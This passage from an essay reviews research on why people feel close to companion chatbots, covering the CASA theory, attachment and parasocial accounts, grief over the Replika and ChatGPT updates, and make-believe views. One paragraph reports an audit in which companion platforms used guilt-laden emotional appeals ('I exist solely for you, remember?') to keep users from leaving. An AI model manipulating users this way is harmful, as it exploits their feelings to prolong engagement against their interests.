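Researchers also disagree about which rules to expect people to use now. After failing to replicate the politeness result, Heyselaar argued that CASA applies only to new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts this and predicts that the original theory will hold for language models because they are still new. But someone using a language model for the first time may have used Siri for ten years, and could apply the rules she learned from it. A theory of learned scripts needs to specify how similar two machines must be for the same script to apply.

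### Attempts to find the scripts

Gambino and colleagues recommend starting with open-ended methods, since an experiment cannot easily test a script that nobody has described. They mention an experiment by Autumn Edwards and her colleagues that also invited free comments from participants. People who had talked with a social robot wrote of feeling connected to it, while those who had heard the same lines from a person found the exchange impersonal. Perhaps people expect less of a robot, so words that sound stilted from a person seem warm from a machine. That would be a specific rule about machines, which researchers could test.

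Lew and Walther came close to describing such rules. In a pilot study, they asked 97 people what they expected from a salesperson and from a chatbot on a shopping website. People expected the chatbot to answer faster but to give them less individual attention, which they rated at 4.26 out of 7 for the chatbot and 5.76 for the salesperson.

In the main experiment, 258 people watched a simulated chat between a shoe shop's representative and a customer. The researchers varied whether the representative was labelled an employee or a chatbot, whether it replied after 8 seconds or 40, and how closely its replies responded to what the customer had said. Viewers found the representative most credible when it was both quick and attentive, and the label made no detectable difference to this. But they found the supposed human more socially attractive, for example as a possible friend, than the supposed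 chatbot (4.06 versus 3.30 on a seven-point scale).

Lew and Walther concluded that people judge humans and chatbots alike on how well they do a job but differently on whether they would like to know them. This is more informative than a general claim that people treat machines socially, because it indicates where people stop applying human rules to machines. But participants watched a stranger shop for shoes, which is a weak test of friendship. The researchers also excluded 115 people who could not correctly recall whether the representative was a human or a chatbot. This was a sensible check on attention, but it removed the people for whom the label had mattered least.

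Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024) tested the media equation more directly against the theory of learned scripts in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*. The media equation predicts that people who treat a device as a person should speak to both in the same way. The theory of learned scripts predicts that if people have a routine for devices, their speech to devices should differ consistently, probably in ways that make it easier to understand.

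The 68 adults and 49 children, aged 7 to 12, each spoke over a video call with a human experimenter and with an Amazon Echo speaker running Alexa. Both partners asked the participant to read short sentences aloud, reported what they heard and asked for a repeat. In 4 of the 24 rounds with each partner, the response was scripted to sound unsure of the word. Both adults and children spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa. They still spoke more slowly to it than to the experimenter after it had understood them correctly, which suggests that they were following a general routine rather than reacting to mistakes.

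Cohn and colleagues also predicted that children would adjust their speech more than adults, because speech recognition misunderstands children more often. Children did raise their pitch more than adults, but they lengthened their sentences less.

The experiment is good evidence that people speak to Alexa differently than to an ordinary adult, but weaker evidence that they learned to do so from using machines. People also slow down for foreigners and in noisy rooms, so they may have been applying a script they already use with human listeners who have trouble hearing. Separating these explanations would require comparing people with very different amounts of experience with voice assistants, and nearly everyone in the study had used one. The pattern is also not universal. Cohn and colleagues cite a study of German children aged 5 and 6 who raised their pitch more for an apparent human than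 for a voice assistant.

The interviews by Pang and colleagues contain better candidates for scripts about intimacy. The 30 participants were in romantic relationships with AI and came from a Chinese-language online community. Its members exchange guides to writing prompts, compare persona settings and celebrate milestones. When an update seems to alter a partner's personality, they work out together what happened. Some of this, such as comparing settings, has no close equivalent in human courtship.

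These routines do not fit the theory perfectly. Members learn many of them from one another rather than from the machine, and they discuss them openly, so the routines are hardly mindless at first. They may become automatic later, as driving does.

### What learned rules explain about closeness

Human-media scripts remove one difficulty with the original theory, which is explaining how a user could overlook for months that her partner is software. A rule for machines already takes that fact into account. But this also makes "mindless" a weaker term than it was for Langer, because someone with a good script for chatbots is simply practised at dealing with them.

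On this view, closeness to a chatbot can also take its own form. Gambino and colleagues want researchers to stop using face-to-face conversation as the standard and ask why somebody might prefer a machine. Some of the research that Pang and colleagues review suggests that people may prefer a chatbot because it is available at any hour, does not judge and requires no care in return. A user who has learned this may tell it a great deal while feeling few of the obligations that would come with telling a friend. Researchers who looked only for human manners would notice that she did not say goodbye and underestimate how much she had disclosed.

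However, a script guides what people do, and intimacy also depends on feeling understood and cared for. The secret is safe to tell under the rule that nobody is there to judge her, but that rule also implies that nobody is there to understand her. It therefore explains her frankness much better than it explains any comfort she takes from the reply.

A script also can't easily explain why she would want one particular chatbot, because rules learned from chatbots in general should work with the next one too. Lombard and Xu list uniqueness among the signals a technology can give, and note that people name and customise their devices. But this describes the preference without explaining why one user has it and another, with just as much practice, would readily switch.

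Loss is the hardest case for the claim that people have learned new rules for machines. Some of the most committed users, who know the most about prompts, settings and version changes, grieve when their companion loses its memory. Experienced users have had years to learn that companies change their software without warning. If their script for machines included that, they ought to find an update annoying, perhaps very annoying, rather than grieve.

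## The case that a lasting bond needs a different explanation

Because general rules do not easily account for grief over one particular chatbot, some researchers think that a theory of social responses can explain only how such a relationship begins. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. CASA explains brief social responses, which any machine with the right cues can draw from almost anyone.
2. An affective bond lasts, and it ties a person to one partner whom an equally capable one could not replace.
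3. A process that works the same way with every machine cannot explain why someone wants only one of them.
4. CASA may therefore explain how a relationship with a chatbot starts, but not what sustains it.

In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) come close to saying that a lasting bond needs a different explanation. They accept that CASA accounts for people's reflexive responses to companion chatbots, but point out that it documents scripts at work in "brief, isolated encounters", while users of these chatbots deliberately build a shared history over long periods. In their view, CASA did not predict a lasting relationship with something the user never mistakes for a human.

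Kirk and colleagues take a milder position. They use CASA to explain why people treat a technology as a social agent at all, and then ask what turns interaction into a relationship. People in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, and recommendation algorithms hold a lot of information about users' tastes, yet most people don't feel close to either. So neither heavy use nor detailed knowledge of the user is enough to create closeness. Kirk and colleagues also note that much of the evidence on how people deal with computers comes from single sessions, which is a gap in the research and not necessarily a limit of the theory.

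The first premise blurs that distinction. The experiments that Nass and his colleagues ran were brief, but a response that appears within an hour may well appear again the next day. The third premise is also doubtful, because a general process and a particular history can together produce a particular preference. Hunger is general, for example, but people still have a favourite restaurant. The argument therefore needs evidence that bonds with chatbots have features that repeated social responses would not produce.

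### Theories made for relationships

Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 intimacy process model describes how one person's disclosure can lead to intimacy. This depends on how the person disclosing interprets the other's response, given his own hopes and fears. If he feels understood and cared for, he is likely to disclose more. The two people swap roles at other times.

In CASA, a friendly question can be enough to make people apply a social rule, but in the intimacy model it does little unless the chatbot's next reply fits what the person has just said. If a user shares news of a promotion and the chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds hard," it has given a warm cue, but the user will not feel understood.

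Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, apply this and other ideas from relationship research to chatbots. They conclude that chatbots can respond in ways people find supportive, which can produce a feeling of connection. Chatbots are less able to exchange roles with their users, because they make only superficial requests. Users never have to negotiate with a chatbot or give anything up for it, and such sacrifices can strengthen relationships between people.

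The model explains closeness better than bonds, since all its steps can take place in a single conversation. Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes how relationships develop over time. It compares a person to an onion, with tastes and opinions near the surface and fears and secrets further in. A relationship grows as the partners cover more topics and reach deeper layers. They weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, and pull back if the drawbacks grow too large.

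According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, relationships with AI companions seemed to follow stages familiar from close human ones, with emotional reliance gradually deepening. Eom and Renner interviewed 20 people who had used chatbots for between four months and five years, recruited through Reddit forums that were mostly about AI companionship. Some described a similar progression. One had created a character to help with a new job in healthcare, began talking to it about other things and eventually called it a friend. Another started by asking for a cookie recipe and came to rely for emotional support on several chatbots (Copilot, Grok and ChatGPT) rather than one.

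Other participants came to use their chatbots less. One talked to a companion less after getting married, but still felt bonded to it and compared it to "a little zoo that lives in my computer". Another used a therapeutic chat every day for six months, then deleted it after learning to do the same thinking alone. According to social penetration theory, people withdraw when a relationship becomes costly or disappointing, but this second relationship had gone well. People rarely drop a close friend because the friend's advice has worked, but they do stop seeing a therapist for that reason.

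The theory is also less of a rival to CASA than it may seem. Moon had already used gradual, reciprocal disclosure by computers to get personal answers from consumers, and attributed its success to social rules.

Attachment theory differs from CASA more sharply. John Bowlby developed it to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers, and Ainsworth and others extended it to adults. The theory proposes that people have an innate system that makes them seek out someone they rely on for safety when they are frightened, hurt or upset. In CASA, cues from the machine trigger social rules, but a person's own distress can activate the attachment system. For example, someone who wakes in a panic may reach for her phone to talk to her chatbot before it has produced a word.

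### Why parasocial theory fits only partly

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial relationships in 1956 to describe how audiences come to feel that they know a television or radio performer. The performer seems to speak to each viewer personally, and loyal viewers may miss him when the programme ends, although he does not know they exist.

Parasocial theory suits chatbots in one important way, because it explains how people can care about someone who does not care about them. It also covers loss, and researchers have studied "parasocial breakups", the distress viewers feel when a favourite character leaves a series.

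Parasocial attachment explains bonds with chatbots less well than bonds with newsreaders, who say good evening to everybody. Eom and Renner's main objection is that parasocial attachment forms toward a fixed figure, whereas a companion chatbot replies to what each user writes and builds up a history with them.

Still, the relationship is far from mutual. Smith and colleagues point out that a chatbot can deeply affect a user, but the user can change only the chatbot's replies, since nothing she writes alters the underlying language model. They compare chatbots with a standard definition of a close relationship, in which partners influence each other strongly, often, in many different ways and over a long time. Contact with a chatbot can be frequent, and nineteen Replika users in one survey averaged two to three hours a day with theirs. But it is less varied than contact with a human partner,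 since a chatbot can discuss cooking dinner but can't help cook it.

A companion chatbot is more responsive than a television character and less affected by the relationship than a friend would be. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* uses the older term "parasocial" in its title but bases its account of dependence on attachment theory.

### Closeness and imagined loss

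The most detailed evidence for bonds comes from *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Replika is a companion app whose users choose the chatbot's role, such as friend, partner or spouse.

In the first study, 101 users answered a survey posted on Reddit. Each rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, a favourite app and their own Replika. They reported how satisfied they were with each, how much they could count on it when things went wrong, and which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best showed their closeness to it. Replika scored higher than everything except the family member on all three measures. The survey asked about a close friend, although De Freitas and colleagues write in their abstract that users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend".

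In the second study, 120 participants, recruited with help from Replika's chief executive, imagined that their Replika had ceased to exist. They imagined the same of a pet and a favourite car, app, brand, voice assistant and game character, and rated how disappointed they would be by each loss and how much they would mourn it.

Measuring mourning as well as disappointment showed that users' answers reflected more than annoyance at losing a useful product. On a 100-point scale, users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing their Replika (75.4 and 74.9). But they expected to mourn Replika more than the app or any of the other products. Replika scored 64.0 for mourning, compared with 46.6 for a favourite brand and 74.8 for a pet.

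The survey had no question about losing a person, so it cannot show that users would grieve for a chatbot as they would for a friend. The score for mourning a brand is also suspiciously high, at nearly 47 points out of 100, so the scale must be measuring something milder than bereavement, at least in part.

### When companions changed

A regulator's order inadvertently created a real loss for the researchers to study. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for all users. Chatbots that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

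De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023. Users wrote about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day before the change, and about 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts did not rise over the same weeks a year earlier, or after a different Replika update that June, so the reaction was not just seasonal or a general dislike of updates.

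Two of the researchers checked 100 of the posts that software had labelled sad. They found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 tied it to the total loss of the Replika. Posts with terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Many users were evidently reacting as customers, though they may also have been grieving.

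The version of the research published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 also covered OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users widely described the new model as colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. The increase is clearer than its size, because the daily counts in the earlier working paper put Replika's starting share closer to 25%.

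Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. Replika users reacted more strongly, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But Replika's abrupt refusal of sex was also a plainer rejection than ChatGPT's cooler tone, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in reactions came from stronger bonds.

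Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes many users who praised GPT-5, the new ChatGPT model, as more professional and capable, alongside others who called it "mechanical" and "rigid" or expressed profound grief. Since users reacted so differently to the same update, the change in cues alone cannot explain the grief. How people had been using the chatbot must matter too.

### Experiments on becoming someone else

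Posts on Reddit cannot establish why people grieved. De Freitas and colleagues proposed that users mourn when they think their companion has lost its identity, and tested this in two experiments with a broader group of companion app users.

In one study, 320 users imagined an update to their chatbot companion. Some read that it would think and act as before, and others read that it had turned cold and was rejecting their attempts to spend time together. Average expected mourning was 8.5 out of 100 in the first group and 50.6 in the second. The average was lower, at 39.0, when the company also offered to bring back the original. People who expected to mourn more also tended to think that the companion was no longer the same one.

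That result suits a theory of social cues almost as well as a theory of bonds, because a companion that turns cold gives fewer friendly cues. The other experiment is more useful. Its 302 participants imagined one of three updates:

- The companion stayed the same. Average expected mourning was 13.9.
- The companion became better at understanding language and emotion. Mourning was 21.4.
- The companion became able to talk with thousands more users at once, and was now deeply in love with over 600 of them. Mourning was 40.0.

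The third version did not say that the companion would treat the user any differently. If closeness came only from cues, her feelings should have depended on what the companion said to her, and nothing in the scenario made its words less warm. Yet she minded a fact about other people's conversations. This suggests that she valued being special to one partner, which is much closer to a bond than to a polite rating.

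A defender of CASA could reply that fidelity is also a social rule, which participants were applying to a machine. That may be true, but participants had to read about the change and consider what it meant, so they were not responding automatically to a cue. This also limits the experiment as evidence for bonds, since people who picture 600 rivals while answering a questionnaire may not think of them during an ordinary chat.

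### Four markers of attachment

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that these relationships meet the full standard for attachment. He organises the evidence around four markers. They overlap with the features of a bond set out at the start, but add the secure base, which is much harder to show.

*Proximity maintenance* means wanting to stay close. In one interview study, 14 Replika users talked to their chatbots daily, some kept the app open at work, and others made it part of lunch or bedtime. One of Eom and Renner's participants has coffee with a companion in the morning and checks in at lunchtime, in the afternoon and evening. These habits suggest proximity maintenance, but many people check the news just as often. The closeness ratings show that users feel close to the chatbot, which is slightly different from seeking it out.

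*Separation distress* has the best support, because the reactions to the updates were public and in many cases clearly about loss.

*Safe haven* means turning to the partner for comfort. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support, and trials have found that talking to a companion temporarily relieves loneliness. One interview participant turned to Claude at night, when it was too late to call a friend, after waking up unsure whether an asthma attack or an anxiety attack was starting. But the same person called Claude "a coping tool" and planned to stop using it once the stressful period was over. Someone can evidently use a chatbot as a safe haven without bonding with it.

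*Secure base*, the confidence to explore that comes from a partner's support, has the weakest evidence of the four, as De Freitas acknowledges. He cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university, and the finding that 18% of the teenagers used companions to practise social skills. But people can practise without feeling attached to what they practise with, as when they rehearse a difficult conversation in front of a mirror. One interviewee came closer to describing a secure base, reporting more confidence and more desire for company since opening up to an AI, but could not tell whether the constant praise was responsible.

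*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a less favourable, independent review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, who checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against the same four functions. They concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show true attachment. The review covered work up to 2025 and did not claim to be exhaustive. Its conclusion still seems right for the secure base, and it does not rule out the more modest claim that some users have a bond.

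### Doubts about the evidence

Nearly all these participants had chosen to use a companion app, and many had also chosen to discuss it online. The people in the closeness study felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, so De Freitas and his coauthors suggested that these users were more reclusive than average. De Freitas told the *Harvard Gazette* that he would expect less extreme reactions from an average person.

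Because of self-selection, these studies can't show how common bonds are. That is less of a problem for the argument, which requires only that some people form them. Self-selection may even support the argument, because CASA was supposed to describe nearly everybody. If fluent, friendly text produced bonds the way it produces politeness, most chatbot users should form one. Yet De Freitas reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT users the same questions about closeness, the users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. He gives no sample size, and ChatGPT is less openly affectionate than Replika, so Replika's better cues could explain part of the difference. But attachment theory offers a more specific explanation, that people are more likely to form unusual attachments when those close to them have been unreliable.

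Expected grief is also weak evidence, because people often overestimate how badly a future event will affect them. A user who tells researchers that she would mourn her Replika may partly be expressing how much she likes it now. Actual shutdowns provide a check. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, Jaime Banks collected accounts from its users. She told Scientific American that they expressed "deep grief", although they understood that the chatbot was not a real person. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, likewise found users who reported grief comparable to losing a human. These are still people's own descriptions of their feelings, but they describe a loss that had happened.

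People mourn objects as well. In *Abrupt Termination*, inbetweenminds recalls the funerals that owners held for Aibo robot dogs after Sony stopped repairing them in 2014. An Aibo moves and responds, but people also grieve for a childhood home, which gives no social cues. So grief alone doesn't show that someone had a relationship with a partner. The other features of a bond must also be present, especially seeking comfort from that partner.

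Some of the distress may not be grief. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that users may be reacting to the sudden loss of a support service, or showing something like the withdrawal symptoms of a behavioural addiction. Users should respond differently to a replacement in each case. Someone who has lost a service should recover when they get an equally good one, and someone in withdrawal should feel relief from any chatbot that satisfies the habit. Only someone who has lost a particular partner should turn down a good replacement.

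Events in China in 2026 came close to testing this. On 15 July, when new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect, at least two large platforms removed the AI characters that users had created. Some users told Sixth Tone that they felt an "emotional void" (*China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, 2026). *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"; 姜, 2026) reports that users disagreed about replacements. Some exported chat logs of more than a million characters and loaded them into programs on their own computers, hoping to keep the partner alive. Others refused because they thought that even with the same data and memories, it would not be the same partner.

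One of those who refused was Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and used to talk to her AI partner after closing. A month after he disappeared, she was still reading their old conversations at night until she fell asleep. If social cues were all that mattered, a good copy should have suited her better than a log that couldn't reply. Her choice strongly suggests a bond with one particular partner, though the evidence comes from a single magazine interview. The users who moved their partners are harder to classify. They may have been content with anything that supplied the same cues, or they may have believed the move had saved the original. Most of the Soulmate users in Banks's study also tried to preserve their companions' personas and recreate them elsewhere.

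### Many responses or one bond

A defender of CASA can accept all of this evidence and still hold that a bond is only the sum of many small social responses. On this view, the user misses a particular chatbot because all of those responses involved it, and she grieves because she suddenly can't continue the many small habits she formed with it.

Several findings support this reply. In the study of imagined loss, frequency of use accounted for about 17% of the variation in how much people expected to mourn, while the type of thing lost accounted for about 6%. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used chatbots socially into five groups, which formed a continuum from treating the AI as a useful object to feeling intimately bonded with it. We would expect a gradual increase like this if bonds are built from small responses, though human friendships also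 range from slight to deep.

Social responses can also keep people talking without any bond. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional appeals when a user tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" The appeals kept people talking longer even in a sample of the general population, most of whom presumably had no tie to the chatbot. He attributes this to people's motivation to care for others, but the older rule against walking out on someone who is upset would explain it just as well.

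Not all users set out to cultivate a relationship, as Eom and Renner suggest. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who did not want to fall in love with an AI character and felt "emotionally hijacked" when he did. He thought he became more attached the more he chatted, an explanation very close to the theory of accumulated responses.

The same reply could be made about bonds between people, where it leaves something out. A baby's attachment to her father also develops through thousands of small exchanges, each of which can be explained by some simpler response. Yet she then does things that none of those responses predicts, such as refusing comfort from a kind stranger who holds her the same way. So even if a bond grew out of social responses, it may now be more than a collection of them.

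To separate the two views, researchers could replace long-term users' companions with copies that have the same manner and stored history. All the users would consent to such changes beforehand, but only half would be told when the replacement happened. If a bond is just accumulated responses to cues, the news should make little difference. If it is a tie to one partner, the users who know should feel a loss while the others notice nothing. The experiment with 600 rivals points toward the second result, but it tested only an imagined case.

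Researchers could also give long-term users a mildly stressful task and then let them choose between their own companion and an unfamiliar chatbot that is just as warm and well informed about them. Habit and attachment both predict that users will prefer their own companion, but only attachment predicts that the preference will grow stronger under stress.

To address self-selection, researchers can randomly assign who gets a companionable chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,026 British adults to talk for four weeks with versions of one language model that ranged from cold and formal to openly relationship-seeking. Such a trial can show whether warmer cues produce stronger ties in people who weren't seeking a tie with a chatbot. To show that people are attached to a particular chatbot, it would also have to offer them a replacement.

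## The case that people take part knowingly

A woman who says goodnight to a chatbot may know that nobody is going to bed, just as a child who offers her doll a drink knows that the cup is empty. On this view, she understands that her partner is software. She may be engaging with it as people engage with a character in a story, or she may have decided that talking to an artificial partner is worth her time.

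### The machine, the depiction and the character

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as a statue depicts a man. Their proposal is meant to explain why people greet robots, thank them and play with them, even though they know the robots are made of metal and plastic.

Michelangelo's *David* is a piece of marble. It is also a statue, because viewers treat some features of the marble, such as its shape, as depicting a man, and ignore others, such as damage to its surface. The statue helps them imagine the biblical David about to fight Goliath. A viewer can point at it and truthfully say "that is marble", "that is a statue" or "that is David".

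Puppets, ventriloquists' dummies and robots depict characters who are present in the room, unlike a statue, whose character belongs to another time and place. Clark and Fischer include Siri and Alexa in this group, and companion chatbots seem to belong there too. In a chatbot's case, the machine is a language model on a company's servers, with a phone to display its output. The depiction is that output, read as messages from somebody. The character is the partner who wants to know how the job interview went, and the user is answering that character.

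Clark and Fischer say that taking part knowingly requires two processes, engagement and appreciation. Theatregoers engrossed in *Hamlet* feel horror when Hamlet stabs Polonius. They also appreciate that they are watching a play, so they don't call an ambulance.

People can switch quickly between treating a machine as a character and treating it as a machine. In one recorded scene, a robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. A woman raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, then tilted her head toward her friends and spoke to them in Danish. CASA explains her toast well, but it doesn't explain her switch to Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest.

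People also differ in whether they play along. About half the people who typed questions to a robot receptionist in a university building greeted it first. Those who did were also more polite, made more small talk and disclosed more about themselves. In other studies, 97% of young people returned a robot's greeting in a laboratory and 78% of people did so in a concert hall lobby, but only 40% returned the greeting of a robotic wheelchair.

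Clark and Fischer argue that social responses cannot be automatic if people vary so much in their willingness to give them. This doesn't follow, because automatic responses such as blushing also vary widely from person to person. The variation does count against Reeves and Nass's claim that everybody responds socially to media. It may also help explain why only some users become close to a chatbot, although "willingness" so far does little more than name the difference between users.

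### Objections from other researchers

One of the commentaries published with the article was *Virtual and real* by Reeves (2023), a founder of CASA. Reeves accepts that people often treat robots as depictions, but thinks this describes their slower thinking. When a dinosaur appears on a cinema screen, viewers' hearts pound and their palms sweat before they can tell themselves it is only a movie. He calls such reactions "natural" and argues that people have both kinds of experience and switch between them, and that neither explains the other. His account leaves much more room for deliberate engagement than *The Media Equation* did.

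In *People treat social robots as real social agents*, Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) object that knowing something is a depiction hardly matters once people are in the situation. Visitors to a haunted house know that the werewolf is an actor but scream anyway. Eng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat after hearing that this would wipe its memories and personality. The cat pleaded with them, and some bargained with it. One said, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

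Eng and colleagues take this as evidence that people treated the cat as a real agent. But people also apologise to puppets, and an apology is a small response to erasing somebody's memories. The scream is better evidence for their view, because it comes too fast to be deliberate.

Clark and Fischer's reply, *On depicting social agents* (2023), treats fast reactions as part of engaging with a depiction. An audience has to imagine Hamlet stabbing Polonius at the moment the actor moves, which leaves no time to reflect. Clark says he sometimes yells "Watch out!" at characters in crime films.

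Another argument in the reply is weaker. Eng and colleagues had written that people see robots as real social agents, and Clark and Fischer answer that seeing something *as* a real agent implies that it only depicts one. But a walker who mistakes a stick for a snake sees the stick as a snake, and the stick doesn't depict one. The two sides disagree about precisely this question of whether chatbot users are imagining a partner or making a similar mistake.

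Clark and Fischer accept that people can react quickly and involuntarily, which also makes their theory harder to distinguish from CASA. Both theories predict that a user will warm to a friendly message before she has thought about it. They differ mainly on whether she stays aware of the machine while responding to the character, and on how easily she could stop responding that way.

### Real feelings about an imaginary partner

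Some philosophers hold a similar position called fictionalism. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe. Mallory draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who analysed fiction as a game in which real objects serve as props, as when children agree to treat a tree stump as a bear.

Mallory describes the make-believe as "prop-oriented", meaning that people use it to learn about something real. For example, someone who says that Lecce is in the heel of Italy's boot is using an imaginary boot to describe a map. The account fits people who ask a chatbot for facts, but it fits users who confide in a companion chatbot less well, because they are interested in the character for its own sake.

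The philosopher Tom Roberts, of the University of Exeter, deals with companionship more directly in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. He argues that people often imagine a chatbot to be a thinking, feeling agent, as they do with traditional fictional characters. These fictions are unusual because the user helps to create them and appears in them. Unlike the hero of a novel, a chatbot's character can fall in love with the person reading its words, within the story. It can also discuss that day's real news.

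Fictionalists have to explain how people can have real feelings about someone they know does not exist. They usually answer that vivid imagining can produce an emotion without belief. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which 150 women students watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias*, where a mother talks about her daughter's death. About 20% of them cried. They were sad about the mother in the story, not the actress, Sally Field.

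Some philosophers call the emotions people feel toward fictional characters "fictional emotions". Clark and Fischer think that a viewer's sadness for a character is real and only the character is fictional. Fiction mostly changes what people do about an emotion, so a viewer may cry for a fictional mother without trying to console her.

A chatbot user also responds to real events. Clark and Fischer point out that when a person plays football with a robot, the character is imaginary but the ball and the kicks are real. Similarly, an imaginary friend played by a chatbot can give real advice, for example about a difficult sister, and the user may sleep better after the conversation.

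Owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo showed that people can have strong feelings for a machine and still see it accurately. On an online forum, some called Aibo a pal or a member of the family, while 75% of the postings contained words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy".

In another study, 90 young people aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer argue that these answers are consistent, because the name "Robovie" refers both to a character with feelings and to a machine that can be sold. However, some participants may just have been unsure what Robovie was. When asked if it was a living being, 38% would not say yes or no.

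### Valuing an artificial partner without pretending

People who know that a chatbot is software can talk to it without pretending it is anything else. A person who plays chess against a computer is playing real chess and doesn't need to imagine that the computer wants to win. Similarly, a user might value telling a chatbot about her day because it helps her think or because she enjoys the conversation.

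A married Replika user told a reporter in 2023 that his relationship with his companion, Lily Rose, was as real as the one with his wife. He may have been mistaken about what Lily Rose is, or he may think a relationship is real because of the time he spends in it and the difference it makes to his life.

The comparison with chess works less well for intimacy, which includes feeling cared for. Unlike a game of chess, care can't be real if the other party doesn't care. A user who feels cared for must therefore be imagining the care, believing in it or responding to it without thinking. Users who want only the conversation, like the person in Eom and Renner's interviews who called Claude a coping tool, can do without the care.

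### Users who believe there is a mind

Some people sincerely think that a chatbot has a mind. The best-known is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Reinecke, writing on a University of Oxford ethics blog, argues that seeing a mind in a chatbot is bound to be common and perhaps irresistible. Closer To Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* predicts that the public will sincerely attribute consciousness to AI faster than theorists can work out whether it is conscious.

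It is hard to say how many people already do so. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) describes studies that point in opposite directions. In one, people rated language models' capacity for emotion about as low as a rock's, while another suggests that a majority may see some form of consciousness in AI.

The wording of survey questions probably matters. Clark and Fischer discuss a study that asked people how far gadgets, including a pillow that could give a hug, had "a mind of its own". They think people could answer this only metaphorically and would have said no if asked whether the pillow *literally* had a mind. Clark and Fischer did not test this, but it is a reason for caution about surveys in which users agree that a chatbot cares about them.

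Banks and Li tested whether people find a chatbot a better companion when they see a mind in it. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum. Each participant read a description of a Replika chatbot called Jackie and then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that it was a program with no mind or emotion behind its warm manner.

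Participants then rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two seven-point scales, one for feeling connected and in step with Jackie and the other for feeling inspired or improved by it. People who had read that Jackie had a mind gave higher ratings for connection, but ratings for inspiration and improvement did not detectably differ. Banks and Li report the gap in connection as 0.42 points, but their other figures imply about 0.8, and a gap of 0.42 would not have been statistically significant with so few people.

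The descriptions did not reliably change whether people said Jackie had a mind, so something else about them may have affected the ratings. The friendlier description may have put people in a better mood.

Banks and Li had also asked participants about AI in general before the participants read about Jackie. Participants rated AI an average of 4.24 out of 7 for abilities such as planning and remembering, but only 2.31 for feelings such as joy and fear. Those who thought AI had more capacity for feeling also saw more potential for connection with Jackie. The feeling ratings and the connection ratings shared about 11% of their variation, after controlling for the ability ratings.

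These results don't perfectly fit either CASA or make-believe. If people apply social rules without thinking, as Banks and Li note, a paragraph about Jackie's mind should make no difference. If they are only playing along, their beliefs about AI in general should not matter much either, because a person can enjoy a ghost story without believing in ghosts. But people who believe in ghosts may find the story more frightening, and belief may likewise make a chatbot's warmth easier to accept.

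The study is much too small to settle the matter, and it provides little evidence about people in long relationships with chatbots. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion, and all the participants were meeting Jackie for the first time.

### Grief, dependence and the word "pretend"

Make-believe can explain some of the grief that follows chatbot updates. A reader who misses the characters in a novel can reread it, but a user whose chatbot has changed has lost her co-author in the middle of the story, along with real advice and an evening routine.

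Users who refuse a replacement, as some did in China when their AI partners disappeared, are harder to explain as knowing participants. Hamlet survives a change of actor, so a chatbot's character should survive a change of software if the new version plays the part well. Theatregoers who dislike a new actor complain about the performance, but they don't think the character is gone.

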